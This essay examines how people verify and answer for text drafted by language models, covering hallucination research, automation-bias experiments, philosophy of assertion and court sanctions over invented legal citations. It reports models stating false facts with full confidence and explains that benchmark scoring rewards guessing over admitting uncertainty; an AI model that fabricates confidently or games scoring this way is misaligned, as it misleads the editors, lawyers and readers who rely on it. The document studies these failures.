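# Human authority over what a language model writes: who asserts, who proposes, and whether the checking works

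## What is the division of labour between a person who asserts and a model that proposes?

A language model is a computer system that is trained on text and writes by predicting what comes next. Lawyers, doctors, encyclopedia editors and the staff of scientific databases now use these models to draft text, labels and candidate facts, but a named person usually still decides what to publish. A common shorthand for this arrangement is that the model proposes and the person asserts. A proposal is a statement, label, link or passage that a model has drafted and no person has yet accepted. A person who asserts a statement puts it forward as true and is answerable if it is not.

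One sentence from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, illustrates this division of labour. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered, without searching the web, that it was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The sentence could pass for a line from a university web page, but the title and year are wrong. Kalai, the paper's first author, completed the dissertation in 2001.

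### From request to publication

Suppose an encyclopedia editor wants this sentence for a short biography of Kalai. She acts first, by making a request. She may ask for something the model has little basis for answering, or word the question in a way that allows only a definite answer. Leaving room for "I don't know" does not always help. Kalai and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

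The model then produces the draft, which may contain a falsehood, as this one does, or leave out something the entry needs. Researchers call output that is fluent and plausible but false or unsourced a hallucination, although some commentators dislike the word because it suggests a mind. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates output that contradicts the material supplied to the model from output that contradicts the outside world. The difference matters to the editor because she can find a contradiction with her own notes by rereading them, but she can't use them to detect an invented dissertation title.

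For that she needs the third step, verification, which means checking a statement against a source or test that does not depend on the model that wrote it. Here the dissertation's title page would be enough. The usual mistake is to check a related fact, such as Kalai's doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, and accept the title without checking it. Asking other models is a poor substitute. In the same test, DeepSeek's R1 model gave a Harvard dissertation from 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave one from MIT in 2007. That disagreement would have warned her of an error, but models can share a mistake, so she could not have relied on their agreement either.

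Counting search results is no safer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and scored each by how much support a web search found for its claims. The score separated true answers from false ones no better than chance (0.47, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It would probably do better in everyday use, because three quarters of the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which many web pages support.

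In the fourth step, the curator accepts or rejects the proposal. The curator is the person who decides which statements enter a document or database and answers for them, and curation is this work of selecting, correcting and refusing. The editor may accept the false title. She may correct the year, feel that she has dealt with the sentence, and leave the title as it is. She may also replace a correct proposal with a wrong one. When she is satisfied, she signs off, which puts on record that she accepts the draft as her own, and from then on the sentence is her assertion.

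The last step is publication under her name. Provenance is the thing most often missing at this step. It is the record of where a statement came from, who or what drafted it, and who accepted it. Without that record, a reader cannot tell whether the dissertation's title came from its title page or from GPT-4o. Other sites may copy the line, and the next editor who looks for confirmation will find the copies. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "Who wrote this?" from "What supports this?", and a "Made with AI" label answers only the first. A useful record for the dissertation line would name the model and the date, the editor, and the catalogue entry or title page the editor consulted.

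### Words, power and answerability

One person can write a text, another can have the power to change it, and a third can answer for it, though talk about authorship tends to blur these roles. A minister answers for a speech that a civil servant wrote, and a newspaper's copy editor can change an article without answering for its claims. In the biography, GPT-4o wrote the words and the editor answers for them, much as courts have held lawyers, not their software, responsible for invented citations.

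It is harder to settle whether she had the power to change them. She had the formal right, but to use it she also needed time, access to the dissertation and permission to hold the entry back. An editor who must approve several hundred drafts in a day has little power beyond that formal right. The draft may also have shifted her own judgement, so that she no longer saw a reason to change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and the opinions they themselves held shifted towards those the model suggested.

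### Why a fluent sentence can be false

Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Spelling has patterns, and models rarely misspell. A birthday has none: nothing about a person's name predicts it, so a model can only have picked it up from text that mentions it. Their proof connects writing with judging. They show that any model can serve as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, according to how probable the model makes them, and that

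rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (there are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one) and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Where no pattern exists to learn, sorting goes badly, and writing must go badly too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Dissertation titles are presumably much the same.

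The second stage refines the model, often with the aim of reducing such errors. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points more on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on these tests are rewarding guessing.

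A stronger claim is that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Cossio sets out the proof, from a 2024 paper by Xu and co-authors, that for any computable model one can construct a set of correct answers that the model fails to match somewhere. Because those answers are chosen to contradict the model, the proof shows that errors cannot be zero in every possible world, but it doesn't show how often they occur in this one. It also allows each question only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues don't count abstention as an error, and point out that a model that always abstained would never err, though it would be useless. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) counters the pessimistic results with some evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their confidence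 roughly tracks how often they are right. Little of this is visible in the prose models write, and GPT-4o's sentence about the dissertation, for example, shows no sign of doubt.

Zhang and colleagues argue that polished writing used to be a rough sign of competence because it took education and editorial labour, and that models have removed almost all of that work. In their experiment, 81 people read summaries, some true and some fabricated. With no other signal to go on, they gave the fabricated summaries an average rating of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result gives no sign that readers can tell the two apart, though it doesn't rule out some ability to do so.

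### Automation bias and automation complacency

Psychologists studied people who supervise fallible machines well before language models existed, starting in the cockpit. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots on simulated flights in the 1990s and described the bias as using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

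The bias produces two kinds of error. One is an omission error, in which a person fails to notice something that the system left out or did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who watched the same gauges, missed 0.18.

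A commission error is accepting something wrong that the system proposed. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for invented patients with software that sometimes raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. In 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alarm, the student left the medicine out, despite having access to a drug reference and instructions to double-check.

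Neither experiment shows that people would be better off without the aid. Skitka's students got 88.67 of the 100 events right with it and 83.68 without. In the prescribing study, students missed the real error in 49.1% of scenarios when they had no software, in 8.3% when the software alerted them correctly, and in 77.8% when it failed to flag the real error and warned about a harmless drug instead. The quality of the prescriptions followed the quality of the software's alerts, as one would expect if the students were adding little.

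Blind faith in the aid wasn't the problem either. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, even though they put its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%, and knew that their gauges were always accurate.

Automation complacency is checking a system less because one expects it to be right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. People whose only task was to watch the automation caught its failures efficiently, however reliable it was, which suggests that people miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes the same pattern in medicine, where clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system is generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. *Complacency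 and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, largely of attention. It reports that both affect experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

It is less certain how far this carries over to checking prose. The cockpit aid sat beside accurate gauges on the same screen, whereas the encyclopedia editor has to leave the draft and find the dissertation. That extra effort ought to make the bias worse, and Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that suggests it does. Among 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Bengio and colleagues also report that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability.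 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording adds to the bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

The standard answer to unreliable output is to keep a "human in the loop". A legal commentary on Mondaq uses the phrase only for a person who reviews, approves or corrects each output before it has consequences, not for later audits, general policies or the monitoring of overall performance. People commonly use the phrase much more loosely, for at least four arrangements.

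In the first arrangement, the person writes and the model edits. The person has presumably looked up the facts, but the edit may distort them. Someone who writes that Kalai "probably" finished in 2001 may get back a smoother sentence without the "probably". *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gives some grounds for this worry. After a cautious text and an assertive one had each passed from model to model about a hundred times, readers found both more credible than the originals, regardless of how much certainty the evidence warranted. This indicates the likely direction of a single edit's effect, but not its size.

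In the second arrangement, the model drafts and the person checks every claim. Only this arrangement fits the Mondaq definition, and the commentary calls it the most expensive, slowest and least scalable form of control. Much of the appeal of a drafting model is its speed, and thorough checking cancels a good part of that advantage.

In the third arrangement, the model drafts and the person checks a sample. If 50 of 1,000 drafted statements are false, an editor who checks 100 at random and makes no mistakes will find about five of the false ones. The other 45 or so will be published unless she decides to check the rest after finding those five. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how often a model is wrong than for removing its errors.

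In the fourth arrangement, the model decides and the person can object. The sentence about the dissertation is published unless someone stops it, whereas under the second arrangement it stays out if the editor does nothing. Nothing prompts anyone to look, so the nearest parallel is Skitka's silent events.

Her name could stand under the biography in all four cases, but signing it may not make her more careful. Mosier and colleagues tested something close to this by making some pilots accountable for their performance, and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, which is a reason not to treat a signature, or a reviewer's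 sincere memory of checking, as proof of a check.

Counting errors before and after review would be better proof. The two most important quantities are the miss rate, which is the share of a model's errors that the reviewer lets through, and the number of false overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct proposal with a wrong one. If a draft contains ten errors and the editor removes six, her miss rate is 40%. If she also makes one false override, five errors reach the reader instead of ten. If she had removed no errors and made no false overrides, her sign-off would have changed who takes the blame for the text but not what was published.

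## Why should a person, and not the model, stand behind a claim?

Some philosophers regard being open to blame as part of making an assertion, so on their view a signature can matter even if it changes only who takes the blame. Others emphasize what the speaker knows, or what the speaker commits to defending. Each view gives a different reason for having a person stand behind a published claim, and a different idea of what that person must do before doing so.

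### Accountability

When a published claim turns out to be false, someone has to correct or retract it, explain the mistake and, if carelessness caused it, bear a penalty. A language model cannot bear a penalty because it has nothing to lose, so, the argument goes, someone other than the model must stand behind the claim. Many journals refuse to list a model as an author for roughly this reason.

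Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, defend the premise about penalties, arguing that nothing can assert unless the people it deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out three conditions for this: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings makes models sensitive to such judgements. But current models seem not to meet the third condition, because there is little reason to think they have interests that a bad reputation could harm. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself, but the reports don't harm it.

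Models can do some of the other things that accountability involves. If the encyclopedia editor tells GPT-4o that it has Kalai's dissertation title wrong, it may well withdraw the title and offer an explanation. But readers of the biography won't see a retraction made in the chat, and the next user may get the same title again.

The argument from accountability should not rest on deterrence, since accountability made no clear difference to Mosier's pilots. It also leaves open who should be accountable. The philosopher Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". A publisher could print corrections and pay damages even if no one had read the draft. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put a name on the text, but the name could be a company's, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the text.

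### Knowledge

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is the usual source for a stricter rule, that one should assert only what one knows. If that is right, the editor must know that the model's sentence is true before she publishes it as her own. Williams and Bayne note that other philosophers require only that the speaker believe the statement, or have good reason to believe it, or that it be true.

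An editor knows what the model's sentence says only if the sentence is true, she believes it, and her belief is not right by luck. Williamson explains the last condition as safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. If GPT-4o had happened to give the correct title, an editor who believed it would have had a belief that was true but not safe, because two other models answered the same question with two other titles, and she could easily have believed one of those. If she reads the title on the dissertation itself, her belief is safe.

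Robert Nozick proposed a related test in 1981, which is whether a person would stop believing a statement if it were false. The test shows why checking Kalai's doctorate doesn't help, since the doctorate would look the same to her whether the model had the title right or wrong.

This doesn't necessarily mean that she has to check every sentence herself. People learn things from thermometers and railway timetables they have never tested, and they might learn from a model in the same way if it has a good enough record on the relevant kind of question. But a low error rate may not be enough for knowledge. Many philosophers deny that someone with a lottery ticket knows before the draw that it will lose, even though it very probably will. An editor with a deadline may find a standard of knowledge too strict for routine work. A rule that requires only good reasons would let her publish on the basis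 of the model's record.

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that neither human review nor computer verification can give a model-written proof proper mathematical justification. Their argument may not carry over to ordinary facts. A proof is itself the reason for believing the theorem, so it could matter how the proof was produced. But the reason for believing that a dissertation has a certain title is its title page, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence stating the title.

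### When nobody can check the answer

Some questions have no title page. A manager may ask a model whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating the cost of a project, and no reference work will settle it. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask when it is reasonable to rely on such advice. They define epistemic warrant as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. Since nobody can observe that directly, they estimate it with a "reliance certificate", which records whether a model's recommendation changes as they vary the question. If the question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, the tests run roughly like this:

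| What the test varies | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same question, ten more times | Laptop or tablet for college students? | No warrant |
| The wording or the order of the options | Tablet or laptop for college students? | No warrant |
| The case, made narrower | For engineering students? | Conditional warrant |
| The case, made broader or moved to a related one | For high-school students? | Basic warrant |

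A recommendation that never changes gets strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 either/or questions with seven models. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got "no warrant" on 25 of them, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model from Meta, got it on 81. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to these results. One question asked whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence, and both changed their answers when the researchers simply repeated the question.

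It is harder to show that the certificate measures what it should. Vardi and Sedoc tested it on 40 further questions whose right category experts had set or reviewed beforehand. The certificate matched that category 30% of the time with GPT-4.1 nano and 60% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while putting every question in the same category would have scored 25%. They also compared the certificate with agreement among people and found a positive correlation for all seven models (from 0.15 to 0.59), though the lowest could easily be due to chance. Agreement is itself an uncertain standard, because people can disagree even on a question of fact. When asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental damage for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8.

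The certificate also falls short of Williamson's safety condition, which partly inspired Vardi and Sedoc. A safe belief stays true as circumstances vary, whereas the certificate shows only that a recommendation stays the same. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could have strong warrant for everything it recommends. A failed certificate is therefore more informative than a passed one. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Kalai, would have failed at the first row of the table, but a model that repeated one wrong birthday would have passed that row.

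Relying on an answer that nobody can check is easiest to defend when the recommendation has survived all these tests, the model does not pass every recommendation, and the decision is easy to reverse. Vardi and Sedoc treat the certificate as one input to the decision. Its most useful result may be conditional warrant, because the manager learns which detail of her situation the advice depends on, and often only she knows that detail.

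### Commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment to give reasons for a statement if challenged. Others may then repeat the statement and refer any challenger back to the person who asserted it. On this view, an encyclopedia works because the chain of people repeating a claim ends with someone who can defend it. If the chain ends with a model's unchecked draft, nobody in it has the reasons that the others relied on.

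Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, uses this approach to distinguish whether a model's words refer to real things from whether what it produces is true. GPT-4o's sentence about the dissertation was false even though it referred to the right man and the right university. Poibeau therefore focuses on commitment and accountability instead of reference.

A person's commitment to a claim doesn't guarantee that she has checked it. An editor can sign a draft she has not read and still be fully committed to it, because she has to give reasons only when someone asks for them, and most readers of a biography never ask. A prudent editor will check beforehand so that she has an answer ready, but commitment doesn't require this, and an editor who expects no challenge has little reason to do it.

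### The Knowledge-Building Partner

*Knowledge-building* is a term from education research for work in which people improve ideas together. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a perspective article from the University of Toronto in the journal *AI*, applies it to models and argues that their output does not amount to knowledge. Three conditions are missing:

- reflective regulation, which is control over one's own thinking, such as noticing that a question needs more evidence;
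- resistance to revision, which presumably means that a claim holds up under pressure and gives way only to good reasons;
- normative commitment, which is close to Brandom's undertaking to defend what one asserts.

The article accepts that models are good at recognising patterns and developing hypotheses, and proposes using them for this in a "Knowledge-Building Partner", a system that supports inquiry without claiming authority over the answer. The design requirements apply to the prompt, the system around the model, and the model itself. For the biography, the prompt might ask for candidate titles and a place to confirm each one. The surrounding software might mark a title as unconfirmed until the editor attaches a source, and the developer might train the model to express doubt when it has little evidence. The article combines methods for explaining a model's output, analysis of the conversation,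 and measures of rational thinking to assess whether people keep control of the inquiry.

This attractive division of labour rests on the claim that reflective control "remains a distinctly human function". But people who have that capacity do not always use it, as Skitka's students showed. They may defer just as much to a system that claims no authority if its answers are usually right. Some philosophers also doubt that models lack these capacities altogether.

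### Can a model assert?

Few philosophers have argued that current models assert things in the full sense. Cappelen and Dever came close in 2021 by suggesting that existing theories of assertion are too tied to human habits and that a broader notion would fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not supplied that notion or shown that it would be better. They consider chatbots "proto-asserters", somewhere between an answering machine and a competent adult speaker.

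Three reasons have been given for taking seriously the idea that language models can make assertions. First, some models, after the right training, plausibly have the function of being informative. Second, models switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and users complain of hallucination only when a model presents a falsehood as fact. Third, models defend, explain and retract what they have written, though imperfectly.

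Critics object that models don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, cannot reason about what a listener thinks, and cannot be sanctioned. Williams and Bayne answer that most of these things come in degrees. A toddler who replies "zoo!" to a question about her day has only some of what an adult assertion involves. Models may have some of it too. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which looks somewhat like belief. The evidence that models can reason about other minds is weaker, and Williams and Bayne call the ability "at best brittle". Some philosophers reject this approach because they think asserting, like promising, does not come in degrees.

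Others explain the appearance of assertion differently. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that users make believe the chatbot is a character who can talk. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Nickel suggests that machines speak for someone else, like a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The usual difficulty is that when a chatbot answers a stranger's question, nobody has the father's role. The difficulty disappears when an editor reads a sentence and adopts it, but only partly when a police department lets software issue traffic fines in its name, because the department has endorsed every sentence in advance without reading any.

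The dispute matters less to the editor than it might seem, because two speakers can assert the same sentence. Even if the model asserted its draft, she would still have to answer for what she publishes. The accountability argument would change if a model had interests that losing credibility could harm, because penalties could then affect it. The editor would still have to ask whether the model knew what it asserted.

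### A correct dose that nobody checked

Suppose staff on a hospital ward ask a pharmacist for the dose of an antibiotic. She asks a model, pastes its figure into her reply and signs the reply without looking up the dose. The figure is correct, and the patient recovers.

If an assertion only has to be true, she did nothing wrong. The same holds if she only has to believe it, provided she believed the figure. Under Williamson's rule she probably did something wrong, because she did not know the dose. The model might easily have produced a wrong figure, and she would have pasted that in too. But she may have recognised the figure from years of dispensing the drug, in which case she already knew the dose. Or she may have had good evidence that this model is almost never wrong about doses, which gave her good reason to believe the figure, though philosophers would disagree about whether she knew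 it.

Accountability is awkward to apply here because there was no harm. But a pharmacist who answers for a dose should also be able to explain it, and if a nurse asks her where the figure came from, she can only name the model. Her hospital could reasonably reprimand her, much as the police fine a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody.

On Brandom's account, she has undertaken to defend the figure. If a doctor challenges it, she can still defend it by showing that the drug reference supports her. But the patient may already have had the drug by then, so a later defence is worth much less for a dose than for a dissertation title.

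By the standard of the Knowledge-Building Partner, she should have started her inquiry from the model's output instead of ending it there. The software is partly at fault if it presented a bare number as settled. A reliance certificate would have been the wrong tool for confirming the dose, which she could have looked up in a drug reference, but one of the certificate's tests would still have been useful. Kidney disease changes the right dose of many drugs, so if the model's figure had changed when she mentioned it, she would have known to check the patient's notes.

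The knowledge rule gives the pharmacist the clearest guidance. Under it, she is at fault even before anyone comes to harm, and she has to open the reference to comply. The rule also takes the most time to follow, and a pharmacist who lacks that time is in a different position from one who didn't bother.

### Authority without control

A serious objection to putting a person behind every claim is that someone with little control over an automated system can end up with the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this problem and names it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

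One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

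Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The machine had indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry. A curator who approved a false sentence is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because the sentence was on her screen in plain language. Anyone looking back will think she should have caught it, and will not see the several hundred other drafts she had to approve that day.

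Requiring a person to sign off can make this worse. Elish cites a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers approve each automatic lane change by touching the turn signal. An "accept" button beside a model's draft can work the same way, because it records a decision without giving the person more time or information to make it.

Ben Green makes a related case about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He finds that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also give officials a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm it does.

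The natural reply is that responsibility should match control, and an organisation can achieve this by giving the curator more control. If it took away her responsibility instead, readers would have nobody to correct a false statement unless someone else became responsible. Elish does not recommend taking it away either. She thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. She objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. For the pharmacist, real control would include time to open the drug reference, information about how often the model gets doses wrong, and the freedom to withhold an answer until she has checked it. The hospital managers who set her workload and chose the model would answer for those decisions.

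This reply works only if such control is possible. If people let errors through even when they have time, sources and authority, as Green's reading of the evidence suggests they might, better working conditions will not make it fair to ask for their signature. The hospital would then have to take responsibility for the doses itself, or stop using the model for them.

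## What do courts, publishers and the law ask of the person who signs, and do people comply?

Courts have penalized lawyers since 2023 for filing material that a language model made up, and judges have had to spell out what a signature requires. In the first widely known case, *Mata v. Avianca* in New York, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a Korean column on AI and law, recounts that the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. The reply was that he could find them in Westlaw and Lexis, the main legal databases, but he did not open either one. He had not verified the citations, because the only source he consulted was the model that had supplied them. The court imposed a penalty of $5,000.

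### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that a signer cannot delegate this duty, and in 1991 that a signature also certifies that the signer has read the document.

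This is closer to a rule of having good reasons than to Williamson's knowledge rule. A lawyer who gets the law wrong after a reasonable inquiry has still complied. A lawyer who signs a false citation without looking it up has broken the rule, even if they sincerely believed it. Signing a correct citation without looking it up arguably breaks the rule too, but a court will hardly ever find out.

Federal courts disagree about whether to penalize an honest mistake when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the problem. In Kansas, a careless signature is enough for a Rule 11 penalty. The appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith if the lawyer no longer has a chance to correct or withdraw the paper.

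The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states have adopted in some form, addressed language models in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts, for example, may not have to reread every contract it later summarises. This is a sensible use of sampling if the client can accept the remaining errors. Lawyers who run a firm must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained and supervised.

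### Who has to do the reading?

Judges have allowed much less flexibility for citations. The most demanding wording comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (March 2026). The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, not counting typing errors, in briefs by two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. They ruled that even one fake case can bring a penalty, because no court paper should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". They took the phrase from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision by the California Court of Appeal.

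In an order, the Sixth Circuit asked two lawyers, Irion and Egli, whether they had used AI, who had written the briefs and how they had checked the citations. Both declined to answer and called the order void. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations. It still fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them jointly responsible for the other side's legal fees on appeal and double costs. A duty to read every citation is easier to enforce than a rule about AI, because a judge can look up a case but usually cannot tell what software wrote a sentence.

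Quick database searches will show whether a case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a case in the High Court of Justice, a barrister for a man seeking housing wrote that a section of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a decision about homelessness. The section exists but says only that the council "may" do this, so confirming the reference would not have revealed the error.

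The English judges ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Such sources include the official law reports, the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. This mattered in the second case before the court, where a solicitor had used his own client's research.

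English courts can respond with anything from a public reprimand to a referral to the police. Lawyers are in contempt of court only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the judges decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer. The judges added that a reprimand alone will rarely be sufficient, and that in future cases they may ask what the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms did to prevent the problem. Such questions would partly address Elish's complaint that blame for a system's failures tends to fall on the nearest operator.

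In July 2026, in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, the California Court of Appeal considered whether a lawyer could leave the checking to a paralegal. Reason published long extracts from the decision. A lawyer named Floyd had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so, and fictitious quotations reached the court. Floyd blamed a communication error. The judges replied that his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review a model's output, and lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite. They ordered him to pay $1,500.

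A careful paralegal would probably have caught these quotations, since they did not appear in the cases. The best reason for the rule is that Floyd knew something that should have made him suspicious, and his paralegal may have had no way of knowing it. As the judges noticed, the quotations stated exactly the point he wanted to make, including one attributed to the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue for the trial. A lawyer who has read the cases can also defend them when a judge asks about them, as Brandom's account of assertion would require.

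The decision is less clear about whether another lawyer could have done the reading for him. The judges criticised Floyd for not planning to have even another lawyer review the additions, which suggests that a colleague's review might satisfy the State Bar. But they also referred to his obligation to review the main authorities personally.

### Five signatures in Kansas

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dealt with five lawyers who had signed the same two briefs. Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for more than thirty years, wrote most of the text in June and July 2025 for a patent case about changing the cursor on a website. He used ChatGPT to find supporting cases. In one request, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour with supporting case law, which left little room for it to answer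 that there was none.

One result was *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a nonexistent case with a docket number, a date and a quotation. The docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal. The judge in that appeal had been Julie Robinson, who was now reading Seth's brief. Robinson listed eleven problems in the main brief. In one, ChatGPT had attributed a true statement of the law to the wrong case; the words came from a famous Supreme Court decision. A reader who knew the law well might have missed that error because the statement itself was right.

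Under penalty of perjury, the five lawyers described what they had done before the briefs went in with their names on them:

| Lawyer | Role | Checking before filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Wrote most of the text with ChatGPT's help | Looked up none of ChatGPT's citations | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in this court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
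| Joe | Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures |
| Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Cooper | Local lawyer who filed the briefs | Read both, looked up no citations | $1,000 |
| Doell | Junior lawyer at Joe's firm | Made small edits to Seth's draft, looked up none of its citations | No fine |

The fines totaled $12,000, according to *Is it real or is it AI?*, a Straight Arrow News overview of recent penalties. Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11, including the four who did not know that Seth had used ChatGPT. She wrote that Joe and Kula could have avoided the problem by not signing.

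Seth said he had meant to check the citations but didn't, either because he thought he already had or because of his state of mind. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. His uncertainty brings to mind the false memories of Mosier's pilots. Robinson was sympathetic but pointed out that Seth could have asked for more time or for help from his colleagues.

Cooper is the most useful example for anyone who reviews a model's drafts, because he did read the briefs. In an earlier filing he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the original case and corrected it. This time nothing looked wrong to him, so he didn't look anything up. Looking up only what seems wrong is a reasonable way to catch a colleague's slips, which often leave visible traces, but it works badly on a model's inventions, which tend to have no visible flaws.

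Joe and Kula argued that their firm's ban on AI for court documents should spare them a penalty, but the ban did not bind Seth, who worked at another firm. Robinson wrote that a ban without training, enforcement or a way to verify citations was not enough. She also rejected Seth's promise never again to use AI to find case law, because it did not address what she considered his mistakes, which were using a tool he did not understand and not checking what it produced.

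Robinson called Doell's position "untenable". Doell was the junior lawyer, and nobody had asked or expected him to question the work of a man with thirty years' experience. She held him to the same duty as the others but varied the penalties according to each lawyer's share of the fault. This is one practical way to match responsibility to control, though a published court order still records that Doell broke the rule.

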